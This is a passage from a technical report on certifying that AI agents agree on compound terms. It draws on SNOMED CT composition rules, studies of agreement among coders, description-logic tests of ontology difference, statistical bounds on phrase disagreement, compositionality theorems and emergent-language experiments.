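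Stating the rule did not remove every disagreement. Pan and colleagues also used pairs of responses for which four people had agreed that one was better on some criteria and worse on others. With the rule stated, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of these pairs. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but those judgements differed from the people's.

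## Shared vocabularies that write down how terms combine

Pan and colleagues had to put the composition rule into their prompts, but some vocabularies come with published rules. A risk matrix is a small example, with two inputs. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of about 300,000 codes for health records, has rules for combining diseases, body parts, procedures and much else.

### How SNOMED CT builds a compound

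Each code in SNOMED CT stands for one clinical idea, called a concept. No vocabulary could have a code for every mixture of disease, body part, side and severity, so users can combine codes into an expression. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Postcoordination Guide* gives this one for severe asthma:

195967001 |Asthma| : 246112005 |Severity| = 24484000 |Severe|

The words between the bars are labels for human readers. The colon introduces a refinement, which narrows a concept by giving one of its attributes a value. Here the concept is asthma, the attribute is severity and the value is "severe". Other symbols join two concepts that must both apply, or put one expression inside another.

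Braces group attributes that belong together. In an example from SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Compositional Grammar Specification*, a surgeon removes a patient's right ovary with a laser and her left fallopian tube by diathermy, which cuts with heat from an electric current. Without the code numbers, and with shorter labels, the expression is:

Procedure : { Method = Excision, Site = Right ovary, Device = Laser } { Method = Diathermy excision, Site = Left fallopian tube }

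If the surgeon's software left out the braces, the record would contain the same codes but wouldn't show which organ the surgeon removed with the laser. Two agents could agree on what every code means and still disagree about what happened in the operation.

The grammar also specifies which scale a term applies to, which "high" alone does not. In the asthma expression, "severe" applies to the severity of the asthma, so an agent does not have to guess. But the expression gives no cut-off for "severe", so two doctors may disagree about which patients it fits.

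A second set of rules, the concept model, limits which attributes a concept can have and which values those attributes can take. "Pain in upper limb : Laterality = Left" is grammatical but breaks these rules, because laterality can describe the limb but not the pain. Clinicians find this shorthand natural, so some software accepts it and rewrites it to attach "left" to the limb.

The rewriting is a composition rule too, and the least settled part of the system. To avoid misreading what the user meant, SNOMED International's *Transformation Level 1* allows software to attach one kind of loose attribute only under certain conditions, one of which is that the attribute occurs only once in the expression. SNOMED International has not agreed on any rules for shorthand beyond the simplest patterns and advises against using it. Ontoserver, a terminology server from the Australian research agency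 CSIRO, doesn't accept the shorthand at all because of the "uncertain semantics" of the proposed rewriting, according to CSIRO's *SNOMED CT post-coordination support*.

### Testing whether two expressions are equivalent

Software removes trivial differences between expressions, such as spaces, labels and the order of the attributes, by converting each expression to a standard form. Other differences depend on what the codes mean. For instance, severe asthma also has its own code, 370221004. Whether that code is equivalent to the expression for severe asthma depends on how the vocabulary defines it.

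If the definition is complete, anything that is asthma and has the severity "severe" falls under the single code, so the code and the expression are equivalent. SNOMED CT also has incomplete definitions, which list features that every case has but that are not enough to make something a case. From an incomplete definition, software could conclude that everything under the single code fits the expression, but not that everything that fits the expression falls under the code.

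A program called a classifier uses the definitions to place each expression in the hierarchy of concepts, and it treats two expressions as equivalent if each is a kind of the other. A hospital that searches for patients with asthma will then find those recorded with either version of severe asthma. Software could once compare expressions by expanding them into their basic parts, but SNOMED International's glossary entry *normal form* warns that this has been unreliable since the underlying logic changed in July 2019.

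### Whether coders choose the same expression

A classifier can compare expressions only after someone has chosen them. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 questions and answers from medical research forms to three professional coding companies, which could use single codes or compounds. The researchers found no significant agreement among the companies. *CUILESS2016* (Osborne, Neu and colleagues, 2018) reports that, even ignoring differences in the added codes, all three companies chose the same main concept in only 33% of cases, and the two that agreed most often did so in 44%.

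The companies might have expressed the same meaning in different ways. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) checked this in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding* by running the same codings through software that tests for equivalence. No two companies had equivalent codings for more than 33% of the items. About half of the paired codings were related, usually because one was more general than the other. So the grammar let software detect many of the disagreements, but it did not prevent them.

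Later studies found slightly better agreement. Osborne and colleagues had two annotators code 1,929 mentions of disorders in hospital notes, all of which earlier annotators had been unable to match to a single code. The two chose the same codes for 52.4% of the mentions. With partial credit for related codes, agreement was 78.2%. For "rightward shift", both chose "midline shift of brain", but only one added "to the right".

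Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, compared how two medically trained annotators coded 231 phrases. The annotators chose identical codes for 67 phrases (29%), and 17 of those differed from a reference coding by two experts. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. They took 0.8 as the minimum for good agreement. Most of the disagreements came from carelessness or gaps in medical knowledge. For example, one annotator coded "MVT" as a multivitamin, when in that text it stood for three cancer drugs.

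These figures mix disagreement about single codes with disagreement about how to combine them. A Chinese trial of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, comes closer to separating the two. ICD-11 also lets coders add further codes to a main one. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* reports the results of a 25-case exam.

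| Cases | Main code correct | Whole answer correct | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compound needed (7) | 93.7% | 91.4% | 0.85 |
| Compound needed (18) | 91.6% | 79.1% | 0.76 |

The coders found the main code almost equally often in both groups, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the codes they had to add. In two-thirds of the errors with added codes, the coders had left out a code.

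Coders disagree more on longer expressions partly because each added code is another chance to differ. If two coders agree on each code 90% of the time, independently, they agree on all of a three-code expression only 73% of the time. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* makes the same point about long expressions. Coders in that study agreed more once software suggested codes from earlier work, and they also used single codes much more often. Using single codes improves agreement by avoiding compounds, but it works only when a code for the whole phrase already exists.

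All these coders were people. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) compared two doctors with commercial software at coding diagnoses from hospital letters. The doctors did slightly better, but a panel of clinicians found about 90% of the software's codings acceptable. The study did not measure how well software builds compounds, because it left out added codes such as severity and side.

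### A difference that no single name reveals

SNOMED CT's definitions use a description logic, a formal language in which each name stands for a set of things. Four symbols are enough here:

- C ⊓ D is the set of things that are both C and D.
- ∃r.C is the set of things that have the relation r to some C.
- C ⊑ D means that every C is a D.
- C ≡ D means that C and D are the same set.

A complete definition of severe asthma is then SevereAsthma ≡ Asthma ⊓ ∃severity.Severe. An ontology, in this sense, is a collection of such statements.

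Suppose two agents handle incidents at a company and share the names Likely, Severe and Escalated. The first agent's ontology, O₁, contains one rule:

Likely ⊓ Severe ⊑ Escalated

The second agent's ontology, O₂, is empty. A tester who compares single names can check six statements, such as "everything Likely is Escalated" and "everything Severe is Likely". None of them follows from either ontology. The agents therefore agree on every relation between single names, but only the first has to escalate an incident that is both likely and severe.

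Research on description logic has a name for what the tester missed. The logical difference between O₁ and O₂ is the set of statements, in the shared names, that follow from O₁ but not from O₂:

diff(O₁, O₂) = {C ⊑ D : O₁ ⊨ C ⊑ D and O₂ ⊭ C ⊑ D}

Here ⊨ means "entails", and C and D can be single names or compounds. If the difference is empty in both directions, the ontologies are inseparable with respect to the shared names. In this case the difference contains the rule, because an incident that is likely and severe but not escalated is compatible with O₂ but not with O₁.

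A program could find this by taking each statement in O₁ and checking whether O₂ entails it. That no longer works when an ontology uses private names as well as shared ones. The first agent might have these three statements instead:

- Escalated ≡ Urgent ⊓ Senior
- Likely ⊑ Urgent
- Severe ⊑ Senior

Urgent is the agent's own name for incidents that need a quick response, and Senior is its name for those that need a senior manager. None of the three statements uses only shared names, but together they entail the same rule as before. The program has to search for such consequences, but it can't try every compound, because twenty names have more than a million combinations with ⊓ and relations like ∃severity allow infinitely many more.

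The computing time depends on the logic. SNOMED International keeps its expressions within a logic, based mainly on one called EL, that a classifier can handle in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size. Testing for inseparability is harder, and Carsten Lutz and Frank Wolter proved in 2007 that it takes exponential time in the worst case for EL ontologies in general. If the logic also has "or" and "not", the worst case becomes doubly exponential, and with some further features no program can decide inseparability for every pair of ontologies.

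The computation is easier when each name has at most one definition and no definition leads back to itself, as in the three statements about urgency and seniority. In 2008 Boris Konev, Dirk Walther and Frank Wolter published a polynomial-time method for EL ontologies of this kind and tried it on different versions of SNOMED CT. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for many practical vocabularies.

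The agents can also run a partial check with little effort. If both add the definition HighRisk ≡ Likely ⊓ Severe, an ordinary comparison of single names will show that HighRisk ⊑ Escalated follows for only one of them. But this check finds differences only in compounds that somebody thought to name.

A statistical test on events might miss the difference because O₂ contains no rule about escalating the incident. A careful second agent would therefore answer "neutral", and the certification protocol sets neutral verdicts aside. The logical comparison needs no events and finds the gap before either agent starts work. However, two agents with identical ontologies may still disagree about which incidents are likely.

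### What agent protocols leave to the agents

Most AI agents don't share an ontology of this kind. *Beyond Message Passing*, the survey from April 2026, compared 18 protocols on nine features. Six concern delivery and format, and most protocols do fairly well on these. The other three concern meaning: whether agents can ask for clarification, keep a shared context, and verify that an action matches what the sender meant. Only a few protocols, such as Google's A2A, Agora and PXP, support these three fairly explicitly. The survey scored the protocols mainly from their specifications, so products that use them may do better or worse.

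The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic designed to connect models to tools and data, has little or no explicit support for any of the three. An MCP tool named "book_flight" can publish the format of its inputs, but nothing in the protocol makes the agent and the tool agree on what a booking involves. Developers must handle this in their prompts and the code around the agents, and each company may do it differently.

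None of the nine features covers how terms combine. Clarification would help if an execution agent asked what "high-risk" includes, but the agent has to notice that the phrase is unclear, and an agent with its own risk table has no reason to ask.

### A factory ontology

*The Semantic Training Gap*, the May 2026 study of industrial agents, tested the effect of restricting an agent to a fixed vocabulary. The model Qwen3-32B answered 72 questions about simulated factories and warehouses in six industries, using tools that query a database. It could type any identifier into a query in one condition, and had to choose from the identifiers in the ontology in the other.

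| | Any identifier allowed | Identifiers from the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifiers | 31 (43%) | 0 |
| Correct results | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

During development, one such error led an agent to report that quality at the bonding station was excellent, when the station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week. Asked about quality problems there, the agent had searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4, so the search returned nothing.

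The improvement is large, but it has little to do with composition. According to the paper, a plain list of permitted identifiers would probably have prevented most of the errors. The experiment also used one model at a time, so it did not measure whether two agents agree. The "ontology" is a set of Python tables that record, for example, which faults can occur at which station. The designer chose tables over formal logic because they are fast to search and engineers can write them without special training, but software cannot draw conclusions from them as a classifier does. The system would reject "BOND-1", but it could not detect that two plants had different rules for incidents that are both likely and severe.

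### Upkeep, coverage and the step from free text

Formal vocabularies are useful because their composition rules can be inspected. Two agents that send the same expression to the same classifier, with the same version of the vocabulary, get the same answer about what the expression includes. If the agents use different rules, an operator can find the difference by comparing the rules, without having to guess which events would expose it.

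These vocabularies take work to write and maintain. For the factory ontologies, *The Semantic Training Gap* estimates 4 to 8 hours of writing per industry, after one to three days of research. Those ontologies had only 6 to 14 stations, though, and real factories can have thousands of pieces of equipment. The estimate also assumes that people already agree on the terms. Two business units may define "cycle time" differently, and the paper leaves them to resolve that. SNOMED CT changes as medicine does, so SNOMED International requires systems that store expressions to record which version each one depends on. Agent protocols of the 1990s and early 2000s also had formal vocabularies, and *Beyond Message Passing* attributes the difficulty of scaling those protocols partly to their reliance on hand-built ontologies.

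Coverage is a problem even for a vocabulary as large as SNOMED CT. In the hospital notes that Osborne and colleagues used, earlier annotators had found no single code for about 30% of the disorders mentioned. Osborne's annotators coded all but 8 of these 5,397 mentions, partly because they could use more of the vocabulary and partly because they gave up the composition rules and could list several codes without stating how they were related. But a list without relations has the same fault as the surgical record without braces.

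Translating ordinary language into the vocabulary is probably the hardest step, because no rule inside the vocabulary governs it. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) gives an example from heating and cooling equipment, where agents must match each manufacturer's sensor names to a standard list of classes. "DISCH" may mean the discharge side of a mixing box on one machine and a position after the heating coil on another. If an agent labels a mixed-air sensor as "discharge air", monitoring software may mistake normal mixing for a broken heating coil and send out a technician with the wrong diagnosis. Akhtar and Freeman propose a glossary in which every entry has a source, a version, an owner and a list of the equipment it applies to, with a person reviewing each classification before it takes effect. This should catch some errors, but it adds maintenance work.

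Operators can make this step easier by having agents fill in forms instead of writing expressions freely. SNOMED International describes forms with separate fields for details such as the diagnosis and the side of the body. The user enters "open fracture of radius" and "left", and the software builds the expression from a template. Two agents that fill in the same form can still disagree about the values, but not about how the values combine. But a form can record only what its designer planned for. A form with only one field for the organ and one for the instrument cannot record the operation on the ovary and the fallopian tube.

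## Whether certification can be extended from terms to compounds

A form with fixed fields determines how its values combine, but agents writing in ordinary language have no such form. Suppose testers have certified "urgent" and "complaint" for two agents and want to know whether they also agree on "urgent complaint". The testers could use the results for the two words to calculate a limit on the agents' disagreement about the phrase, test the phrase itself, or test the rule that joins the words. They could also test some phrases and infer the rest, or have the agents compare examples whenever either uses the phrase.

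### Adding up the error rates

Calculating a limit takes no new tests. It assumes that both agents combine the words by the same logical rule, such as "and", so that an agent's verdict on the phrase depends only on its verdicts on the words. Write D(X) for the set of events on which the agents contradict each other about X, and P for a set's share of all events. The proof has two lines:

- On an event outside both D(X) and D(Y), the agents apply the same rule to the same verdicts and agree about XY, so D(XY) lies inside D(X) ∪ D(Y).
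- Therefore P(D(XY)) ≤ P(D(X)) + P(D(Y)).

If each word has a contradiction rate of at most 5%, a two-word phrase has a rate of at most 10%, and a three-word phrase at most 15%. If each word's upper bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of two bounds is too low can reach 10%. To keep both the contradiction rate and the chance of error within 5% for a two-word phrase, testers have to halve both limits for each word. By the exact method, that raises the number of clean comparisons per word from 59 to 146. This still takes little testing overall, because the same tests cover every two-word phrase built from the certified words.

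The proof requires definite verdicts, but the protocol sets neutral ones aside. For the sum to hold, testers must also count an event as a disagreement when only one agent has a definite verdict on it. Schoenegger and colleagues call this "contrary divergence".

Even when every assumption holds, the limit can be useless for a rare category. In a hypothetical example, two agents sort 1,000 messages, and each calls a message an "urgent complaint" when it considers the message both "urgent" and a "complaint".

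| Messages | "Urgent", agent 1 | "Urgent", agent 2 | "Complaint", agent 1 | "Complaint", agent 2 | Who calls it an urgent complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Agent 1 only |
| 30 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent 2 only |
| 200 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| 200 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| 540 | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The agents contradict each other on 30 messages, or 3%, for each word. The Wilson upper bound is about 4.0%, so both words pass at τ = 0.05. Each agent finds 30 urgent complaints, with none in common. The contradiction rate for the phrase is 6%, exactly the sum of the two words' rates, so the limit is correct. But if agent 1 asks agent 2 to answer all the urgent complaints, agent 2 answers 30 messages, none of which agent 1 meant.

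Stricter tests of the words would have given little warning of the disagreement over the phrase. For each word, 260 messages get a yes from at least one agent, and the agents disagree on 30 of them, or 12%. For the phrase, 60 messages get a yes from at least one agent, and the agents disagree on all of them.

### Testing the phrase as if it were a word

Testers can put "high-risk" on the list and test it like any other term. This catches disagreement from any source, but the ordinary contradiction rate is again low when agents disagree about a rare category. Suppose two agents each call 15 of 1,000 payments high-risk, with none in common. They contradict each other on 30 payments, or 3%, so the phrase passes at τ = 0.05.

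It passes because the 970 payments that neither agent flags count as agreement. With 1,000 comparisons, the Wilson bound allows up to 38 contradictions at this threshold, so any phrase that each agent applies to 19 events or fewer passes automatically. The coverage floor does not prevent this, because a firm "no" also counts as a definite verdict.

Categories like "high-risk" are usually rare on purpose, since flagging half of all payments would help nobody. Testers should therefore measure disagreement among the events that at least one agent flags:

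d = (b + c) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of events both agents flag, b the number only the first flags, and c the number only the second flags. In the example, d is 30/30, or 100%.

This measure needs its own threshold. Two agents that each flag 30 payments and share 27 of them disagree on 6 of 33, or 18%, although that is only 0.6% of all payments. Many operators would accept that much disagreement. If one agent gives the orders, the more useful figure may be b / (a + b), the share of its flagged cases that the other agent misses. Here that is 3 of 30, or 10%.

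It also needs more events. If 3% of payments are flagged by at least one agent, testers need about 1,700 payments to find 52 flagged ones. If only one payment in a thousand is flagged, they need about 52,000. A filter that picks out suspicious payments would reduce the work, but the test would then miss any disagreement about the payments it leaves out. Nobody has to label the payments by hand, because the test only compares the agents with each other.

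The larger difficulty is the number of phrases to test. A vocabulary of 1,000 terms gives 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs. Order matters because "risk assessment" and "assessment risk" mean different things. At 52 comparisons each, testing every pair takes about 52 million comparisons, while testing the single terms takes 52,000. Phrases of three different words would take about 52 billion.

These figures are not corrected for the number of tests. If nearly all the phrases were slightly worse than the threshold, a test with a 5% error level would pass about 50,000 of them. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate at 5%, testers can divide the error level by 999,000. The exact method then requires 328 clean comparisons per phrase, or about 328 million in total.

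Few operators need all those phrases. A company whose policies contain 40 important compounds could test each on 52 flagged events, which would require finding the events and making 2,080 comparisons. That seems feasible, but it doesn't cover phrases that an agent makes up while working.

### Testing the rule, the scale and the cut-off

A test of the composition rule can avoid the problem of rare events. Two yes-or-no words can apply to an event in four combinations: both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Testers pick one event of each kind, using events where the agents already agree about both words, and ask each agent whether the phrase applies. A rule gives a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and the four answers identify which one a consistent agent uses. For example, an agent that uses "and" says yes once, while one that uses "or" says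 yes three times.

Real agents are not perfectly consistent, so testers might want 52 clean comparisons for each combination, or 208 in total. Because they test each combination separately, the common events to which neither word applies cannot outweigh the rare ones.

Words with more levels need more questions. A table with five levels of likelihood and five of impact has 25 cells, and an agent could have filled in each one separately. Testers can ask fewer questions only if they assume something about the combination rule. Zadrozny illustrates this with numerals in *From compositional to systematic semantics*. The value of "347" is 10 × 34 + 7, where 34 and 7 are the values of its two parts. If the rule must have the form ax + by + c, three suitable examples are enough to find a, b and c.

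Testers can be wrong about how an agent combines terms. Suppose an agent multiplies likelihood by impact, but testers assume it uses a weighted sum and try the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent scores all three as 0, so the testers predict 0 for (1, 1), but the agent's score is 1. They would discover the error only by testing a fourth pair, such as (1, 1).

For a gradable adjective like "high", testers also need to know the scale, the comparison class and the cut-off. They can state the class and the scale, such as "compared with other card payments, by chance of fraud", then find the cut-off by asking about payments that differ only in that chance. If each question halves the remaining range, seven questions are enough to find a consistent agent's cut-off on a scale of 100 steps. The descriptions should give the chance as a number, because language models can be poor at placing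 a single item on a scale.

With two cut-offs, c₁ below c₂, the agents contradict each other on the events between them. If F(c) is the share of events at or below c, the contradiction rate is

F(c₂) − F(c₁)

Suppose one agent flags payments with more than a 2% chance of fraud and the other flags those above 5%. If 40 of 1,000 payments are above 2% and 10 of those are above 5%, the agents disagree on 30 payments, which is 3% of the total but 75% of those the first agent flags.

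An operator who knows the cut-offs can tell both agents to use the same one. Schoenegger and colleagues sketch a renegotiation step in the protocol that would keep the reading of whichever agent has more definite verdicts on record. Both agents may lack verdicts on a new phrase, in which case a person would have to choose. Agents may not follow a stated rule, and the proposed experiment on returned goods would measure how much stating one helps.

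### Testing a sample of phrases

Software engineers face a similar problem when a program has too many combinations of settings to test. One solution is a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For a program with ten on-off switches, six tests can cover every on-off combination of every pair of switches, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024.

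The same method works for phrases with several slots. In the table below, each cell completes a phrase, such as "high-risk customer" or "medium-value account".

| | Risk | Value | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | customer | payment | account |
| Medium | payment | account | customer |
| Low | account | customer | payment |

These words can make 27 phrases. The nine in the table contain every pair of words from different slots, so "high" occurs with each noun and "risk" with each object. At 52 comparisons per phrase, testing these nine takes 468 comparisons, while testing all 27 would take 1,404. With ten words per slot, 100 of the 1,000 phrases would be enough. The method assumes that any disagreement about a three-word phrase comes from one of its pairs, so agents that agreed about every pair but had a special rule for "high-value customer" could pass.

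For two-word phrases the method saves no tests, because covering every pair of words means testing every phrase. Testers would have to settle for a list in which each word occurs at least once in each position, which takes only 1,000 phrases for 1,000 words. But they would have to infer how an agent combines "high" with "risk" from how it combines "high" with some other word. That inference is reasonable only if agents combine terms systematically, applying the same rule to phrases of the same form.

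Random sampling doesn't need that assumption. If testers draw 59 phrases at random from those the agents use and all of them pass, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the phrases would fail the same test. This takes 3,068 comparisons, at 52 per phrase. The guarantee only limits the share of phrases that fail, so "high-risk" could still be one of them.

### Why compositionality is not enough

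It may seem that agents whose language is compositional must combine terms systematically. But compositionality requires much less. Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any assignment m of meanings to expressions can be encoded in a compositional one, μ, such that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Here s.t is the expression built from s and t. The new meaning of s is a function that gives the meaning of s.t when applied to the meaning of t, and gives the original meaning of s when applied to s itself.

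Zadrozny's example is "high". A high wall is a tall one, but the high seas are the open sea. The new meaning of "high" is in effect a table with one row for "wall" and another for "seas", and the rows need not be similar. An agent whose "high" worked like this could give ordinary verdicts on "high" alone, and on "high value" and "high priority", but give "high risk" an unrelated meaning.

Westerståhl, in *On the Compositional Extension Problem*, objects that results of this kind come from changing the meanings. Anyone could get the same effect by making each expression's new meaning a pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions would then be synonymous, so substituting synonyms could never break compositionality. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer this and other criticism, and emphasise that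 the old meanings can be recovered from the new ones. On either view, knowing that an agent's language is compositional does not tell testers what to expect from an untested phrase.

Zadrozny's remedy is to allow only certain kinds of rule, so that an agent can fail a test. Suppose an agent reads "a or (b and c)" as "(a or b) and c". No logical rule can produce that reading from the truth values of "a" and "b and c". If a is true and b is false, "b and c" is false whatever c is, but the agent's verdict on the whole expression still changes with c. A tester who sees two different verdicts for the same truth values of "a" and "b and c" knows that the agent is not following an allowed kind of rule.

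### What agreement on words leaves open

A certified core assigns meanings to only some expressions. Logicians have studied when such a partial assignment can be extended to all the expressions of a language and remain compositional. An assignment is compositional in their sense if replacing parts of an expression with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole, as long as the expressions before and after the replacement both have meanings.

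Westerståhl proved in 2004 that a compositional extension always exists if the parts of every meaningful expression also have meanings. A core of single words meets this condition because the words have no parts. But the extension is usually "far from unique", in Westerståhl's words. Synonyms limit the possibilities, because if "risk" and "hazard" mean the same thing, "high risk" and "high hazard" must too. In a core of 1,000 words without synonyms, however, each of the 999,000 two-word phrases could have any meaning. Two agents that both interpret phrases compositionally could therefore agree on every word and still disagree about every phrase.

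Wilfrid Hodges proved a related theorem in 2001, which Westerståhl restates. It goes from wholes to parts. Suppose whole instructions already have meanings and every other expression is part of at least one of them. The theorem has two conditions:

- The given meanings are compositional.
- Replacing an expression with a synonym never turns a meaningful instruction into a meaningless one.

There is then exactly one extension in which each expression's meaning is what it contributes to those instructions. It is unique in which expressions are synonymous, not in what they mean. The second condition is stronger than it looks. "Run" and "runs" seem to be synonyms, but replacing "runs" with "run" in "John runs" gives an ungrammatical sentence, although writing the grammar differently can avoid the problem.

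Together, the two theorems suggest that testers learn more from phrases than from words, although neither theorem is about two speakers. Under Hodges's conditions, enough meaningful instructions determine which words are interchangeable within them. Speakers who agree on words may still disagree on phrases.

Testers who certify phrases should also include their parts, because otherwise no compositional extension may exist. An example adapted from Westerståhl has these given meanings:

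- "Hazard" and "risk" are synonyms.
- "High risk" and "red" are synonyms.
- "Flag high hazard" and "flag red" have different meanings.

"High hazard" has no meaning of its own yet. A compositional extension would have to make it synonymous with "high risk", and so with "red". "Flag high hazard" would then have to mean the same as "flag red", but it doesn't. If the testers had included "high hazard" on the list, they would have had to face the conflict at once.

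### Languages that agents developed themselves

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested whether successful communication shows that two agents share a systematic rule. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, they used small neural networks that developed their own languages. They trained a sender to describe an object in a string of symbols and a receiver to reconstruct the object from the string. Each object had two to four attributes, such as colour and shape. The agents trained on 90% of the possible combinations and then had to communicate about the rest. For example, they might train on blue triangles and red circles and then encounter a blue circle.

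With enough possible objects, the agents handled new combinations almost perfectly. But the more successful languages were not reliably the more compositional ones. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a correlation in 141 settings and found a significant one in only four. One of their measures, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message is devoted to one attribute:

posdis = average over positions j of [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

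I(sⱼ; a₁) is the mutual information between the symbol in position j and the attribute it reveals most about, I(sⱼ; a₂) is the same for the attribute it reveals second most about, and H(sⱼ) is the symbol's entropy. A score of 1 means that each position describes only one attribute. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations scored from 0.02 to 0.72.

The researchers analyzed one of these languages, in which each message used three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 possible values each. The table shows how often the receiver got an attribute right when one symbol stayed in place and the others were shuffled between messages.

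| Symbol left in place | First attribute correct | Second attribute correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% |
| Second | 1% | 68% |
| Third | 89% | 1% |

The first symbol was almost useless alone, so a test of single symbols would have found almost nothing in it to certify. But it resolved ambiguities in the other two symbols. When the researchers shuffled only the first symbol in messages that the receiver had decoded correctly, the receiver got both attributes right in just 61% of them.

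Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote two languages by hand to describe pairs of values from 1 to 31. In the first language, each symbol named one value. In the second, one symbol gave the difference between the values and the other gave their sum, both wrapping around at 31 like hours on a clock. The figures below show how accurately one type of network handled pairs it had not trained on.

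| Language | Asked for the two values | Asked for their difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Names the values | 97% | 6% |
| Names the difference and sum | 8% | 97% |

Each language worked well for one task and badly for the other, so two agents that handle new messages well in one job may fail with the same vocabulary in another.

Measures of compositionality can also miss the kind of rule that matters for "high-risk". *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested seven measures on artificial languages, some with more complex rules than the one for intersective phrases like "blue circle". Only one measure gave high scores to all the languages with the more complex rules. Most scored those rules as a lack of compositionality.

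Later work weakens the conclusion that successful languages need not be compositional. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, reports that in 2022 Conklin and Smith re-analysed the setting of Chaabouni and colleagues. The agents had often used several forms for the same meaning, which lowers the usual scores. Once Conklin and Smith allowed for this variation, they found that compositional structure reliably emerged and helped agents handle new combinations. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) adds that regularity correlates strongly with success early in training, but the correlation disappears once the languages are regular enough. That could explain why the 2020 study found so few correlations. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), which trained agents to forage together, reports that the languages of larger groups scored high on a common measure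 of compositionality.

Agents can succeed without a systematic rule if they meet only familiar cases. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained pairs of agents to communicate how many dots were in a picture, from one to five. The agents were right about 95% of the time, even when the sender and receiver saw different pictures with the same number of dots. But each number had its own message, which could not be broken into meaningful parts, and for six dots the sender typically reused the message for five. Testing only the trained numbers would not have revealed this failure.

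These networks were much simpler than the language models behind today's agents, so the results are a caution about testing methods and can't be used to estimate how often agents disagree. The older and newer studies both show that success on tested messages can leave the rule for combining words unclear. Another reason to prefer systematic vocabularies is that they can be easier to learn. When Chaabouni and colleagues trained new receivers on existing languages, the receivers tended to learn more compositional languages faster, with correlations of up to 0.87.

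### Comparing examples when the phrase is used

Agents can also check a phrase each time they use it. The policy agent sends "flag high-risk cases" with some test cases, without revealing its own verdicts. The execution agent gives its verdict on each case, and the two compare answers before any work begins. If the answers differ, the agents ask a person or agree on a definition.

A few examples will reveal a large gap but often miss a small one. If the agents disagree on a share q of the cases the sender would flag, then n random examples from those cases reveal at least one disagreement with probability

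1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The agents with the NIST and OWASP tables disagreed on 120 of the 150 reports that at least one of them flagged. Two examples chosen at random from those 150 would include a disagreement about 96% of the time. If the agents disagreed on only 10% of flagged reports, ten examples would include a disagreement about 65% of the time, and it would take 29 examples to raise that to 95%.

Both agents should supply examples. If the policy agent reads "high-risk" narrowly and the execution agent reads it broadly, the execution agent will also flag every example the policy agent would flag. The extra cases appear only when the execution agent sends its own examples.

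Another safeguard is to let an agent signal that it hasn't understood a message. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Nikolaus in which the receiver could do this. The option made the agents better at handling new inputs but their language less compositional. The receiver had to notice a problem before it could signal one, whereas comparing examples can reveal a difference that neither agent suspects.

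The examples used for certification should resemble the agents' actual work. The two agents that count frauds differently should be asked whether they would close an account after a given set of payments, not whether each payment is fraudulent.

The check adds a delay to each instruction, but agents can save the answers. If they draw the examples at random from the cases that at least one of them flags, the answers can count towards a later certificate for the phrase. Answers about examples that an agent chooses itself cannot count, because it may choose only easy ones.

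### Choosing a test for each source of disagreement

When agents combine the same words by different rules, the most efficient method is to test the four cases in which each of two words applies or does not apply. Adding the error rates is not a reliable check here, because the proof that it works assumes the agents share a rule. Testing a sample of other phrases is also unreliable, unless there is evidence that each agent uses one rule throughout.

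When a phrase depends on missing information, certification can supply that information only if it stays the same from one request to the next. For card payments, a bank can test and record a scale, a comparison class and a cut-off once, then repeat the test when it changes its agents. If the missing information is the purpose of a particular request, as with the painted leaf, the sender has to state it, and examples can show whether the receiver has understood it.

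A compound with a stipulated definition has to be tested as a whole, because its meaning may have little to do with its separate words. The test for "high-risk" in the AI Act should include cases like the charity and the bank, and testers should repeat it whenever the law changes.

The sum of the error rates was designed for only one source of disagreement, small disagreements that add up. It works well enough for common phrases, but for rare ones testers still have to check the phrase on flagged events.

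An operator usually won't know in advance why two agents might disagree, so for an important phrase it makes sense to test the phrase itself first, on flagged events. That test can reveal all four kinds of disagreement. If the phrase fails, testing the rule or the cut-off can help find the cause.
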